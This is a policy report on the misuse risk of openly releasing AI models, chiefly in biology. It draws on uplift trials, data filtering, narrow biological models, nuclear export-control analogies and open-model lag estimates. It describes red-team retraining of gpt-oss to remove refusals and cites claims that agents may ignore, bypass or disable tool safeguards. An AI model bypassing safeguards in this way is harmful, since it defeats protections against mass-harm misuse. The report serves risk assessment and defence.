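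A large uplift in the laboratory might not produce an equally large rise in attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgment, and forecasters had expected far more participants to finish the core tasks than did. But a doubling would still be serious if it came from software that nobody could withdraw.

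### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The Active Site trial took eight weeks of laboratory sessions. Developers often want an answer sooner, so many test the model by itself. OpenAI ran an unusually severe test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking.

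OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions for the test. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

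On the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what a misuser might get by evading its safeguards. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. In cybersecurity it never beat o3, and neither model could break into the simulated computer networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either area.

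On the second question, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all open models from Chinese companies. Before modification, at least one of these models scored the same as or close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. After modification, gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the group, though often by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests and found the modified model three to five points ahead of a version of R1 that could search the web. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

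The test is biased in both directions. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it but did not retrain the rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerates what the release added. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple software tools, and did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data, so a determined attacker might get more from the model than they did.

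More basically, the test scored models, mostly on harmless stand-in tasks, and did not measure what any person could do with them. Comparing the model with o3 also made the result look more reassuring than a comparison with OpenAI's strongest product would have, because by then the company was already treating another closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Even so, retraining the model before release was a real advance on earlier practice, in which developers mainly reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests.

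### Open models since gpt-oss

By November 2026 the models available for comparison had changed almost completely. Reflection AI compared Beam with twelve other open models, including gpt-oss-120b. All thirteen scored between 48% and 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, where a score of 31% beats the median expert's. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone had averaged 41% on a version of the same test. The two versions may differ in difficulty, but many open models now probably answer questions on this subject better than the closed models of mid-2025 did.

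Many of them also refuse fewer dangerous requests. Reflection AI gave each model 398 high-risk biological requests that it should have refused. Beam refused about 65%, gpt-oss-120b 61% and one other model 77%, but the other ten each refused at most 36%. When so many available models answer dangerous questions without being modified, a new model's refusals do little to reduce what a misuser can get.

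Reflection AI judged Beam by marginal risk and rated the model's effect as "Limited" in all four areas of severe risk it assessed. In biology it relied partly on a trial with 20 people who had no scientific background. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a rival open model, and they had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. An expert's scores averaged 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

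This is weak but relevant evidence that Beam adds nothing for novices beyond what Kimi K3 provides. Reflection AI also concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but this is harder to support because no group worked with the internet alone. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's combined total. That may have been chance, but a median poorly describes a danger that depends on rare successes. A larger trial would have shown whether one novice in ten can get that far.

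Reflection AI's account of its biological tests doesn't mention testing a version of Beam retrained for harm, a precaution OpenAI had taken with its own model fifteen months earlier. Beam came first on the pathogen test, but only by a fraction of a point. That narrow margin supports the view that this release changed little. But the next developer can now cite Beam's score as part of the baseline, which is how the small steps Wallace and colleagues warned about accumulate.

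### Removing hazardous material before training

A developer can also try to lower a model's marginal risk by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on either a full or a filtered collection of text. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, or 8 to 9% of all documents. A more selective version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

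O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did no better than chance on one form of their test of hazardous knowledge, and saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. This is probably because such safeguards mostly hide knowledge the model still has, while an attacker has to teach a filtered model from the beginning.

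Filtering is closer to the principle behind the fuel rules than a trained refusal is, because it leaves the misuser more work. But a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool, and no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack. They point out that a person who can find the information by searching may gain little from the model. This is only partly reassuring, because the novices in Zhang and colleagues' control group could search the web freely and still did far worse on most tests than those with AI.

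OpenAI had less success when it roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in the training of gpt-oss. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, since a model can learn the same fact from the documents that remain. Still, the result suggests that a developer's statement that it reduced hazardous data gives little information unless the developer also tests what the model knows.

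A 6.9-billion-parameter model is small, and there is little direct evidence about filtering in frontier models. So far, results have improved with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. *DETER* (2026) describes a related technique that suppresses a subject during training. Undoing this suppression took more retraining than undoing the effect of filtering, and the advantage also increased with model size.

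Much of this research uses a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests a filter that can remove short passages instead of whole documents. Its models were too small to show truly dangerous abilities, so the paper tried to keep medical knowledge out of them instead. Medicine overlaps with biology much as hazardous biology overlaps with legitimate biology, so this is a reasonable test of the filter's precision. The test can't show whether a much larger model would work out the missing facts from what it knows about related subjects.

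Developers have been slow to use these methods fully. Reflection AI filtered Beam's training data for explicit material and personal information, and says it will add filters for particular harms in future training. A regulator could reasonably ask for these filters sooner, at least from developers planning to publish a highly capable general-purpose model. Filtering costs little, but it has to happen before training, so a request made when the model is ready for release would be too late.

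### Novices, skilled individuals and well-funded groups

The same release can add a great deal for one misuser and almost nothing for another. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recommends that, before testing, developers describe the misuser they have in mind by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Three broad groups of misuser are enough to show how much the added help varies.

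Novices have received most of the attention. They are numerous and have the most to learn, but they also have the most work left to do, and they may not be able to tell whether a model's answer is correct. The trials show large gains for novices in answering questions but, with the models of 2025, at most a modest gain in the laboratory.

Skilled individuals, such as a trained scientist with a grievance, are fewer and start much closer to success. Gupta and colleagues left them out of their study, reasoning that such people can already plan an attack without AI and that the test in safety policies is whether a model enables people who otherwise couldn't. This is a reasonable way to test those policies, but it leaves out part of the risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points to experts in neighbouring fields, who may use AI to fill a gap in their knowledge. These experts already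 have the practical skills that novices lack and are better able to spot a model's mistakes.

The size of the gain is not enough by itself to measure the added risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose a release raises the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.04% for each of 1,000 novices who try, and from 5% to 8% for each of ten skilled people. The novices' chance quadruples and the skilled group's rises by 60%, but the expected number of successes grows by 0.3 in each group. A study limited to novices would find the larger relative gain but miss half of the added risk.

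The evidence on skilled people is limited and old. OpenAI's trial with 50 experts used GPT-4, and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts used Claude 3 and found no significant uplift. Both results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Trials with experts are also harder to design, because a researcher who already does well without AI has less room to improve on an ordinary test. Such a trial would need tasks that are difficult even for specialists, or a measure of the time they save.

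Well-funded groups, including governments, can hire experts and buy equipment, so general advice adds little for them. An open release may still give them a model that they could not afford to build and can retrain in private. Wallace and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker in their test of gpt-oss. Even such a model may add little for the richest states, which can train their own. There are few public measurements of what a release adds for well-funded groups. As Zhang notes in the taxonomy, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, but this statement is not evidence that it would.

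A skilled team can also remove a model's safeguards or improve its dangerous abilities and publish the result, which novices can then download without having the team's skill.

### The evidence for each class of model

The evidence is best for frontier models, and most of it concerns biology. It shows that these models can greatly improve a novice's performance on written tasks, but gives no sign of an equally large improvement in the laboratory. The laboratory results come from 2025 models, so they do not show that the current generation is safe to publish. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. The greatest need is for a larger trial that uses current open models, modified as a capable attacker might modify them, and includes some participants who already have laboratory skills. A comparable trial in cybersecurity would also help, since none of the four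 recent trials covered it.

Few such studies have examined low-capability models. Wallace and colleagues concentrated on gpt-oss-120b and left aside the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The case for releasing low-capability models freely is mostly an inference that they add little for a misuser because better models are already available. This is sound for most purposes, although a small model may still appeal to someone who needs to run many copies cheaply or has no access to larger machines. It also depends on the models' absolute capability staying low. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models could reach High capability if progress continues at its recent pace. A comparison with other open models would then offer little reassurance.

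There is hardly any such evidence for narrow models. The trials tested general-purpose models that a novice can question in plain language, and their results cannot be applied to a model such as Evo 2. A novice would probably gain little from Evo 2 alone. Specialists are the most likely to gain, but recent trials have mostly left them out. Researchers have also not yet established whether filtering protects biological models as well as it protects language models. A regulator deciding on a narrow model today would have to rely on expert judgment about what the model lets a trained biologist do that existing tools do not.

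## Finding routes that avoid the threshold

A limit on enrichment does nothing to stop a reactor fuelled with natural uranium from producing plutonium for a weapon. Natural uranium would rank as the safest fuel by enrichment alone, because it contains less uranium-235 than any enriched fuel, yet three of the hardest cases in the history of non-proliferation involved reactors designed to run on it. A threshold for AI models would have the same weakness if someone could get dangerous help from models that all fell below it.

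### Three reactors that needed no enriched fuel

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it called a peaceful explosive. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. It ran on natural uranium and used heavy water from the United States as its moderator. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. Henry Kissinger, then the US secretary of state, told the Canadian foreign minister that US safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*.

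North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which started up in 1986, runs on natural uranium with graphite as the moderator. North Korea built it without a foreign supplier, and its design resembles that of British reactors from the 1950s whose details Britain had made public. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze the reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two light-water reactors. The new reactors would have been easier for inspectors to monitor, and their dependence on imported fuel would have given suppliers continuing influence, even though that fuel would have been more enriched than Yongbyon's. The agreement collapsed before either reactor was complete. North Korea restarted the Yongbyon reactor in 2003 and used plutonium in its first nuclear test in 2006.

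Other governments feared that Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak would produce plutonium for a weapon, so the 2015 nuclear agreement required Iran to redesign it. The new core would have used fuel enriched to at most 3.67% instead of natural uranium, and Iran would have sent the spent fuel abroad. Raising the enrichment would have reduced the risk of a weapon, because the redesigned core would have produced far less plutonium. Iran filled the original reactor vessel with concrete in January 2016, but the redesign was unfinished and the reactor had never operated when Israel bombed the site in June 2025.

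Natural uranium is not especially dangerous by itself, and Canada has generated electricity with it for decades under international inspection. To get plutonium from it, a government also needs a suitable reactor, a moderator that absorbs few neutrons and a plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. A rule based only on enrichment, applied to each item separately, will miss the danger of having them all.

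### Controls on the whole route

Kissinger responded to the Indian test with a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters rather than a large public conference. In its first proposal, now among the National Security Archive's documents, the United States asked for "special restraints" on exports of enrichment technology and of reprocessing technology, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. These meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at first called the London Club. In *Why was the NSG created?*, the group traces its origin to the discovery that buyers could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes.

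The suppliers agreed their first guidelines in 1977. According to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, buyers must physically protect exports and may not use them in any nuclear explosive. Suppliers also control whether a buyer can pass the goods on, and they show restraint in selling plants for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* adds that a buyer must have IAEA safeguards to receive anything on the main list, which includes reactors as well as fissile material.

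That list also covers heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite. They contain no uranium, so they have no enrichment level to measure. Suppliers control them because they allow a reactor to run on fuel that counts as harmless under the enrichment rules. In 1992 the group added a second list for dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools and lasers, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also help a weapons programme.

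The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export law. Members tell each other when they refuse an export, so that a buyer turned down by one member can be refused by the others too. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. Members have made exceptions for political reasons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's timeline records a 2008 policy statement on civil nuclear cooperation with India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. In 2011 the group tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing exports.

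Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to have a cooperation agreement with a country before exporting reactors or significant amounts of nuclear material there. The partner generally needs American consent to enrich or reprocess what it receives or any plutonium that a supplied reactor produces. A partner without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. If such a partner tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand the return of what it exported.

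Klyman and Piliero overstate the concessions when they describe all these partners as giving up enrichment and heavy-water reactors. Most have accepted supervision of the sensitive steps instead of giving them up. The United Arab Emirates did give up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement, but Japan enriches uranium and South Korea has long run heavy-water power reactors, and both have agreements with the United States.

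Enrichment still matters under these rules, but so do the reactor, the moderator, the separation plant and the plutonium produced. The National Academies committee on advanced reactors similarly named reprocessing as one of the most important factors in assessing a fuel cycle, because separated plutonium is no longer evenly mixed with intensely radioactive waste. An AI regulator who copied only the 20% enrichment threshold would leave out the controls that suppliers added after 1974.

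### Narrow biological models as the counterpart

Narrow models for biological design are the nearest AI equivalent to the natural-uranium reactor. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, describes such tools as "narrow but highly capable". Tests and compute thresholds designed for chatbots miss most of these models, but the best of them can do things in their field that no general-purpose model can.

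A lower compute threshold for biological models, such as the one in the 2023 American executive order, covers the largest models but not necessarily the most useful ones. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review based partly on expert interviews, that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on particular tasks. In one comparison, specialised models predicted gene activity better than general DNA models did, although further training might close the gap. A developer can therefore build the best available tool for one task and stay well below a threshold meant for models like Evo 2.

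Surveys suggest that a minority of these tools cause serious concern. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes how RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, earlier assessed 57 leading tools. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that each warrants individual review. The other 29 received neither rating. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source.

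A broader survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3%. That figure overstates the problem, because a tool that identifies crop diseases, for example, may need none. It would be more useful to know how many high-concern tools have safeguards, and whether those safeguards still work once someone has downloaded the model.

Reactors and biological models can avoid a threshold in similar ways, but a biological model usually leaves more of the work undone. A reactor produces weapons material, which the operator still has to separate. A biological model produces a prediction or a design, and somebody still has to make and test the result in a laboratory.

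### Data withheld from Evo 2 and ESM3

Some developers have tried to limit what their open models can do by leaving data out of training. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data. It kept viruses that infect only bacteria, which researchers hope to use against antibiotic-resistant infections. For the open version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and on some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do.

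These omissions made ESM3 noticeably worse on tests about viruses and left Evo 2 poor at tasks involving viruses that infect humans, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). In *Evo 2*, the Arc Institute's review of the model's first year, the developers report that testers who tried to get dangerous viral proteins from it got "effectively random" results.

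Those results apply to the models as published. Later testing by some of Bloomfield's co-authors found that further training could restore part of the missing ability. The Arc Institute's launch announcement for Evo 2, *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), said the team had "ensured" that the model would not give productive answers about the excluded pathogens. No developer can promise this about a model that other people can retrain. By March 2026, users had downloaded Evo 2's models more than 100,000 times from one hosting site alone, far too many copies to recall.

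Withholding data leaves a misuser with extra work, as low enrichment does, but much less of it. Enriching uranium takes an industrial plant that few countries have, while extending a biological model takes suitable data, specialist skill and some computing power, all of which are much easier to get. Withholding data is therefore better treated as an easy precaution that stops casual misuse than as a barrier on the scale of enrichment.

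Excluding training data also makes models less useful for science. A model that can't predict what makes a virus more harmful may also be unable to confirm that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can identify in advance a few data points whose removal would prevent harmful predictions while preserving closely related useful ones. The National Academies see excluding large amounts of data as the main option, and Arc and EvolutionaryScale did roughly that.

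### Restricting the data or the users

Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict the most sensitive data before model developers can obtain it. They sort biological data into five levels by how much it would help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of biological data, would have no restrictions. The highest would cover experimental results about the properties that enable some viruses to cause a pandemic. Qualified scientists would study such data in secure computing systems, where they could run their own programs but take out only checked results. Models trained there on the most hazardous data would have to stay there, so nobody could release them openly.

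More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on biological data, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) stresses that most data would stay open under the proposed framework. Like the suppliers' controls on heavy water, these controls would restrict something that makes an otherwise tolerable item dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such controls could even make open release easier to justify, since a published model is less worrying if the data needed to misuse it is hard to get.

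The proposal applies to new data, because nobody can recall what is already public. It assumes that models need experimental results about how viruses behave, not just genetic sequences, to acquire the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues admit this may be wrong. Some models already make useful predictions about viruses from sequences alone, and if larger models generalise well from public sequences, controlling experimental data will achieve much less. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak, when sharing data quickly could save lives.

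A different approach controls who can use the finished model. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, an NTI paper, propose four levels of risk. Anyone could download or use a tool at the lowest level. At the other three, they set a stricter condition for downloading the whole model than for using it through an interface that the developer controls:

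| Risk level of the tool | Who could download the full model | Who could use it through a controlled interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

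A level 1 tool might predict whether two proteins will interact. Carter and Butchello's example of a level 4 tool is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory results. A model's level rises if it uses new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

Carter and Butchello's example for level 2 is a model trained on a wide range of genetic sequences but not yet validated in a laboratory. Evo 2 came close to fitting this description at its release. Under their framework, Arc would have had to ask people who wanted the weights for something like an institutional email address, while letting anyone use the model online. Researchers have since confirmed some of Evo 2's designs in the laboratory, which Carter and Butchello count as a reason to consider a higher level. A model's proper level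 can therefore rise after its weights are released, when the developer can no longer restrict access to them.

Some companies already work this way, partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind provides an interface where anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download its weights. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an interface and openly releases only a smaller version, for academic research.

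*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) also favours checking users, through a three-tier scheme modelled on the identity checks banks use to prevent money laundering. It argues that filters on a model's inputs and outputs are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do.

Checks on users also have drawbacks. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer ones or in poorer countries. Small academic groups may also struggle to keep checking applicants after the student who built a tool has left. A controlled interface can help by giving access to scientists who lack the computers or programming skills to run a model themselves. The burden seems reasonable for the highest-risk tools, since few people need them, but it would be hard to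 justify for the 29 leading tools that received neither a Red nor an Amber rating.

### Small general models with tools

Someone seeking to misuse AI might also combine models and tools that each fall below the threshold. For example, a small general-purpose model has little specialist knowledge of biology, but it could supplement this with a specialist tool if it can work as an AI agent, which plans a task and carries it out with other software. The agent could choose the tool, prepare its input and explain its output, so the user could give instructions in plain language even though the tool can't accept them. Testing the model's general capabilities and the tool separately would not measure what they can do together.

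*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that combinations of agents and biological tools may have abilities that are not apparent when testers examine each part alone. An agent can cause this problem without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise people need to use existing tools. The brief relies largely on expert opinion and describes its conclusions as preliminary.

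Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They found that agents based on language models could carry out initial interactions with biological tools. This is a long way from completing a whole project, and they call for targeted tests of whether agents can also do design work. Teran reports that programming agents have made the code of biological tools more accessible than it was in mid-2025 and can help users build new tools.

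This evidence is mainly about frontier agents, and little public research shows whether a model that fits on a laptop can do the same. It would probably be less reliable today, because operating several tools in sequence gives a weak model many chances to make a mistake. But small models have improved quickly, as Puri found in a study of open language models, and an agent can call on a larger model for the hard parts. The large tool may also get smaller. One research group used Evo 2 to train a compact model for studying how DNA folds, which cut the time and memory needed for later work by a factor of 500.

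Safeguards built into the tools may not solve the problem. The Frontier Model Forum cites experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them, and warns that agents might also help users approximate a restricted tool from published research. Developers of closed models can respond by controlling the agent. OpenAI, for example, restricts GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that can connect to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, to a programme for trusted users. When both the agent and the tool are open, no company can monitor the combination or shut it down.

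In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary in a scientific journal, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue that the riskiest future systems may simply connect steps that look ordinary, so reviewers have to examine the whole chain. They also want evaluators to consider what a model could gain from more biological data, as well as what it can do when tested.

Regulators could not test every combination of agent and tool, but they could start with the 13 Red tools, which already cause concern. Pairing these with the five best open agents would make 65 combinations to test, and each new agent would add 13 more. A national testing institute could manage that, especially if it ran the same tasks each time.

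The order of release limits what such tests can achieve. A nuclear supplier that has sold a country a reactor can still refuse to sell it a reprocessing plant. Eight of the Red tools are already fully open, so regulators can no longer withhold that half of the combination. They can only influence the agents that developers have not yet published and the physical services that a misuser would need afterwards. The most important of these services is probably DNA synthesis, because a design is harmless until somebody makes it. In February 2026 two US senators introduced a bill that would require DNA manufacturers to screen orders and verify their customers. Both checks are currently voluntary in the United States.

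### Expertise and laboratory work as barriers

Someone who downloads a narrow biological model still has most of the work to do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users often have to understand both biology and programming, choose the right tool, prepare the data, interpret technical results and combine several tools. The people who can do all this are mostly trained scientists, who need less help. On this view, a narrow model resembles low-enriched fuel, because neither is much use without a difficult further step.

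That step is mostly laboratory work and remains difficult even for experts. When Arc's researchers used a specialised version of Evo 2 to design viruses that infect only bacteria, 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. This was a scientific achievement, but the researchers needed a well-equipped laboratory to find out which designs worked. Teran's review still describes the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what people can do in a laboratory as a significant constraint. It adds that large biological models are poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, and that automated laboratories can run particular procedures but not the range of tasks a human researcher handles. The novices in Active Site's trial also had trouble with hands-on work, even with help from general-purpose models.

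The objection is convincing in the case of a novice who has only a narrow model, and it is a good reason to leave most such models unrestricted. It is much weaker for people who are already experts. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the danger that AI may bring existing abilities to more people from the danger that it may let sophisticated groups do things that were previously impractical. Narrow design tools matter more for the second danger, and a barrier that stops only beginners does not reduce it.

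Both barriers may also weaken while a published model is still in circulation. Agents are already reducing the skill needed to operate the tools. In a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated laboratory, GPT-5 designed and carried out 36,000 experiments within a single type of workflow. Teran expects that in two to five years some systems will design, test and retrain in continuous automated cycles, which may remove the need for the laboratory expertise that now limits who can use a design. The date could easily be wrong, but regulators of spent reactor fuel already have to plan for a protective barrier that weakens over time, and regulators of open models should too.

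How much this matters for a particular release depends on what else will be available once automated laboratories can do everything a skilled technician does. A tool that is ordinary today will probably be obsolete by then, so withholding it now would achieve little. The concern is greater for a model with an unusual ability that other open models are unlikely to match soon, for instance because it was trained on private experimental data.

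### When "narrow" means "low-enriched"

Narrowness in a model is not equivalent to low enrichment in fuel, because the number of subjects a model covers does not determine how much work it leaves for a misuser. A narrow model may leave nearly all the work, or it may do the one part that an expert could not have done alone.

The equivalence does hold for narrow models in domains with no plausible connection to mass harm, such as models that forecast local rainfall or transcribe speech. People could still misuse them in less serious ways, but a regulator concerned with weapons has no reason to restrict them. The equivalence also holds reasonably well for many biological models, including those that make limited predictions, cover only harmless organisms and don't produce new designs. These models fall into Carter and Butchello's lowest level, and anyone should be free to download them unless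 tests with a capable agent show a problem.

Open release should not be the default for models built around the properties that make pathogens dangerous, particularly those that learned from new experimental data and can produce working designs. Their small size and lack of general ability do not reduce the harm they could help cause. A developer should have to show why such a model needs to be open, because a controlled interface would serve most legitimate users.

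Broad biological models such as Evo 2 are harder to classify. As published, Evo 2 is weak on the viruses that matter most, which supports lenient treatment. But that weakness comes from a choice about training data that later users can partly reverse, and the model's usefulness across many organisms is itself a risk factor in Carter and Butchello's framework. Before releasing the next model of this kind, the developer could ask independent specialists to extend a copy, using the data and agents that a capable misuser might have, and to judge how much work it takes to restore the missing abilities. If they could do so quickly, the developer should limit downloads to verified users, regardless of how the model scores without those changes.

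## Estimating whom a restriction delays, and for how long

Withholding a model delays misusers only until they find something as good elsewhere. The delay may last years or be zero, and it is likely to be longer for a lone amateur than for a government. Nuclear suppliers have been trying to impose such delays since the 1970s, and researchers have studied how well those efforts worked.

### What nuclear supply controls achieved

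One way to measure the effect of supply is to compare countries that received nuclear help with countries that did not. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) made this comparison using data on more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. Even help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann concluded that the United States and other major suppliers should reconsider how willingly they provided peaceful nuclear help.

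Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb*, also from 2009, examined a narrower category called sensitive assistance, which includes help with enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. His result is less surprising than Fuhrmann's, because sensitive assistance removes the hardest steps. Kroenig's finding supports the special restraint that suppliers adopted after India's test.

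The countries in these two studies did not receive nuclear help at random. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek reactors and training, so an agreement may reflect its intentions without having caused them. Also, only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so classifying one or two of them differently could change a statistical result. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises a similar doubt about whether statistics can identify the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at all.

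Nicholas Miller reaches a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. A nuclear energy programme makes a country technically more able to build a weapon, but Miller argues that two political effects largely offset this. The programme makes a secret weapons effort easier for outsiders to notice, and it gives the government more to lose from sanctions. These effects may not always be enough, since several countries now developing nuclear energy, such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia, are in unstable regions where a government might want a weapon.

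Miller's findings and Fuhrmann's can both be partly right, because a country can have a cooperation agreement without an energy programme. A country that has received training but has no power stations gains skill without becoming dependent on foreign fuel. Supply controls can therefore work by supervising recipients and keeping them dependent, as well as by refusing supply. A developer that hosts an AI model has some of the same influence over its users, and gives it up by publishing the weights.

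The strongest argument against supply controls comes from R. Scott Kemp, who later led the article calling for a lower limit on HALEU. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) reviews twenty countries' efforts to develop the gas centrifuge, an enrichment machine whose basic design dates from the 1960s. It concludes that nearly all states could build one without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with modest resources that many developing countries could now match. By this account, access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News adds that today's policies would not have stopped the historical programmes.

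Kemp therefore wants governments to reduce the demand for weapons through politics and international norms. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls the article well researched but doubts that it will settle a debate that has divided American specialists since 1945. The centrifuge histories show that a determined state can succeed without suppliers, but they are weaker evidence of how much sooner it would have succeeded with their help. A delay of some years can matter if diplomats use it.

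Together, these studies suggest that supply controls delayed countries that depended on outside help much more than countries with their own engineers. The delay also shrank over time because ordinary industry kept improving, even though the centrifuge itself hardly changed. A delay from withholding an AI model should shrink faster, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

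### How far open models trail closed ones

For many people who want a withheld model, the obvious substitute is the next open model that performs as well. The usual way to estimate the wait is to count the months between the release of a closed model and the release of a later open model with similar test results.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published such a comparison for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. The July comparison used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program, and a simulated attack on a company's network, in which a model has to plan and carry out dozens of steps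 by itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately estimated that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the US frontier across a broader mix of abilities, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Open model | Type of test | Lag behind a comparable closed model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
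| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attacks | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Mix of general abilities | About 8 months |

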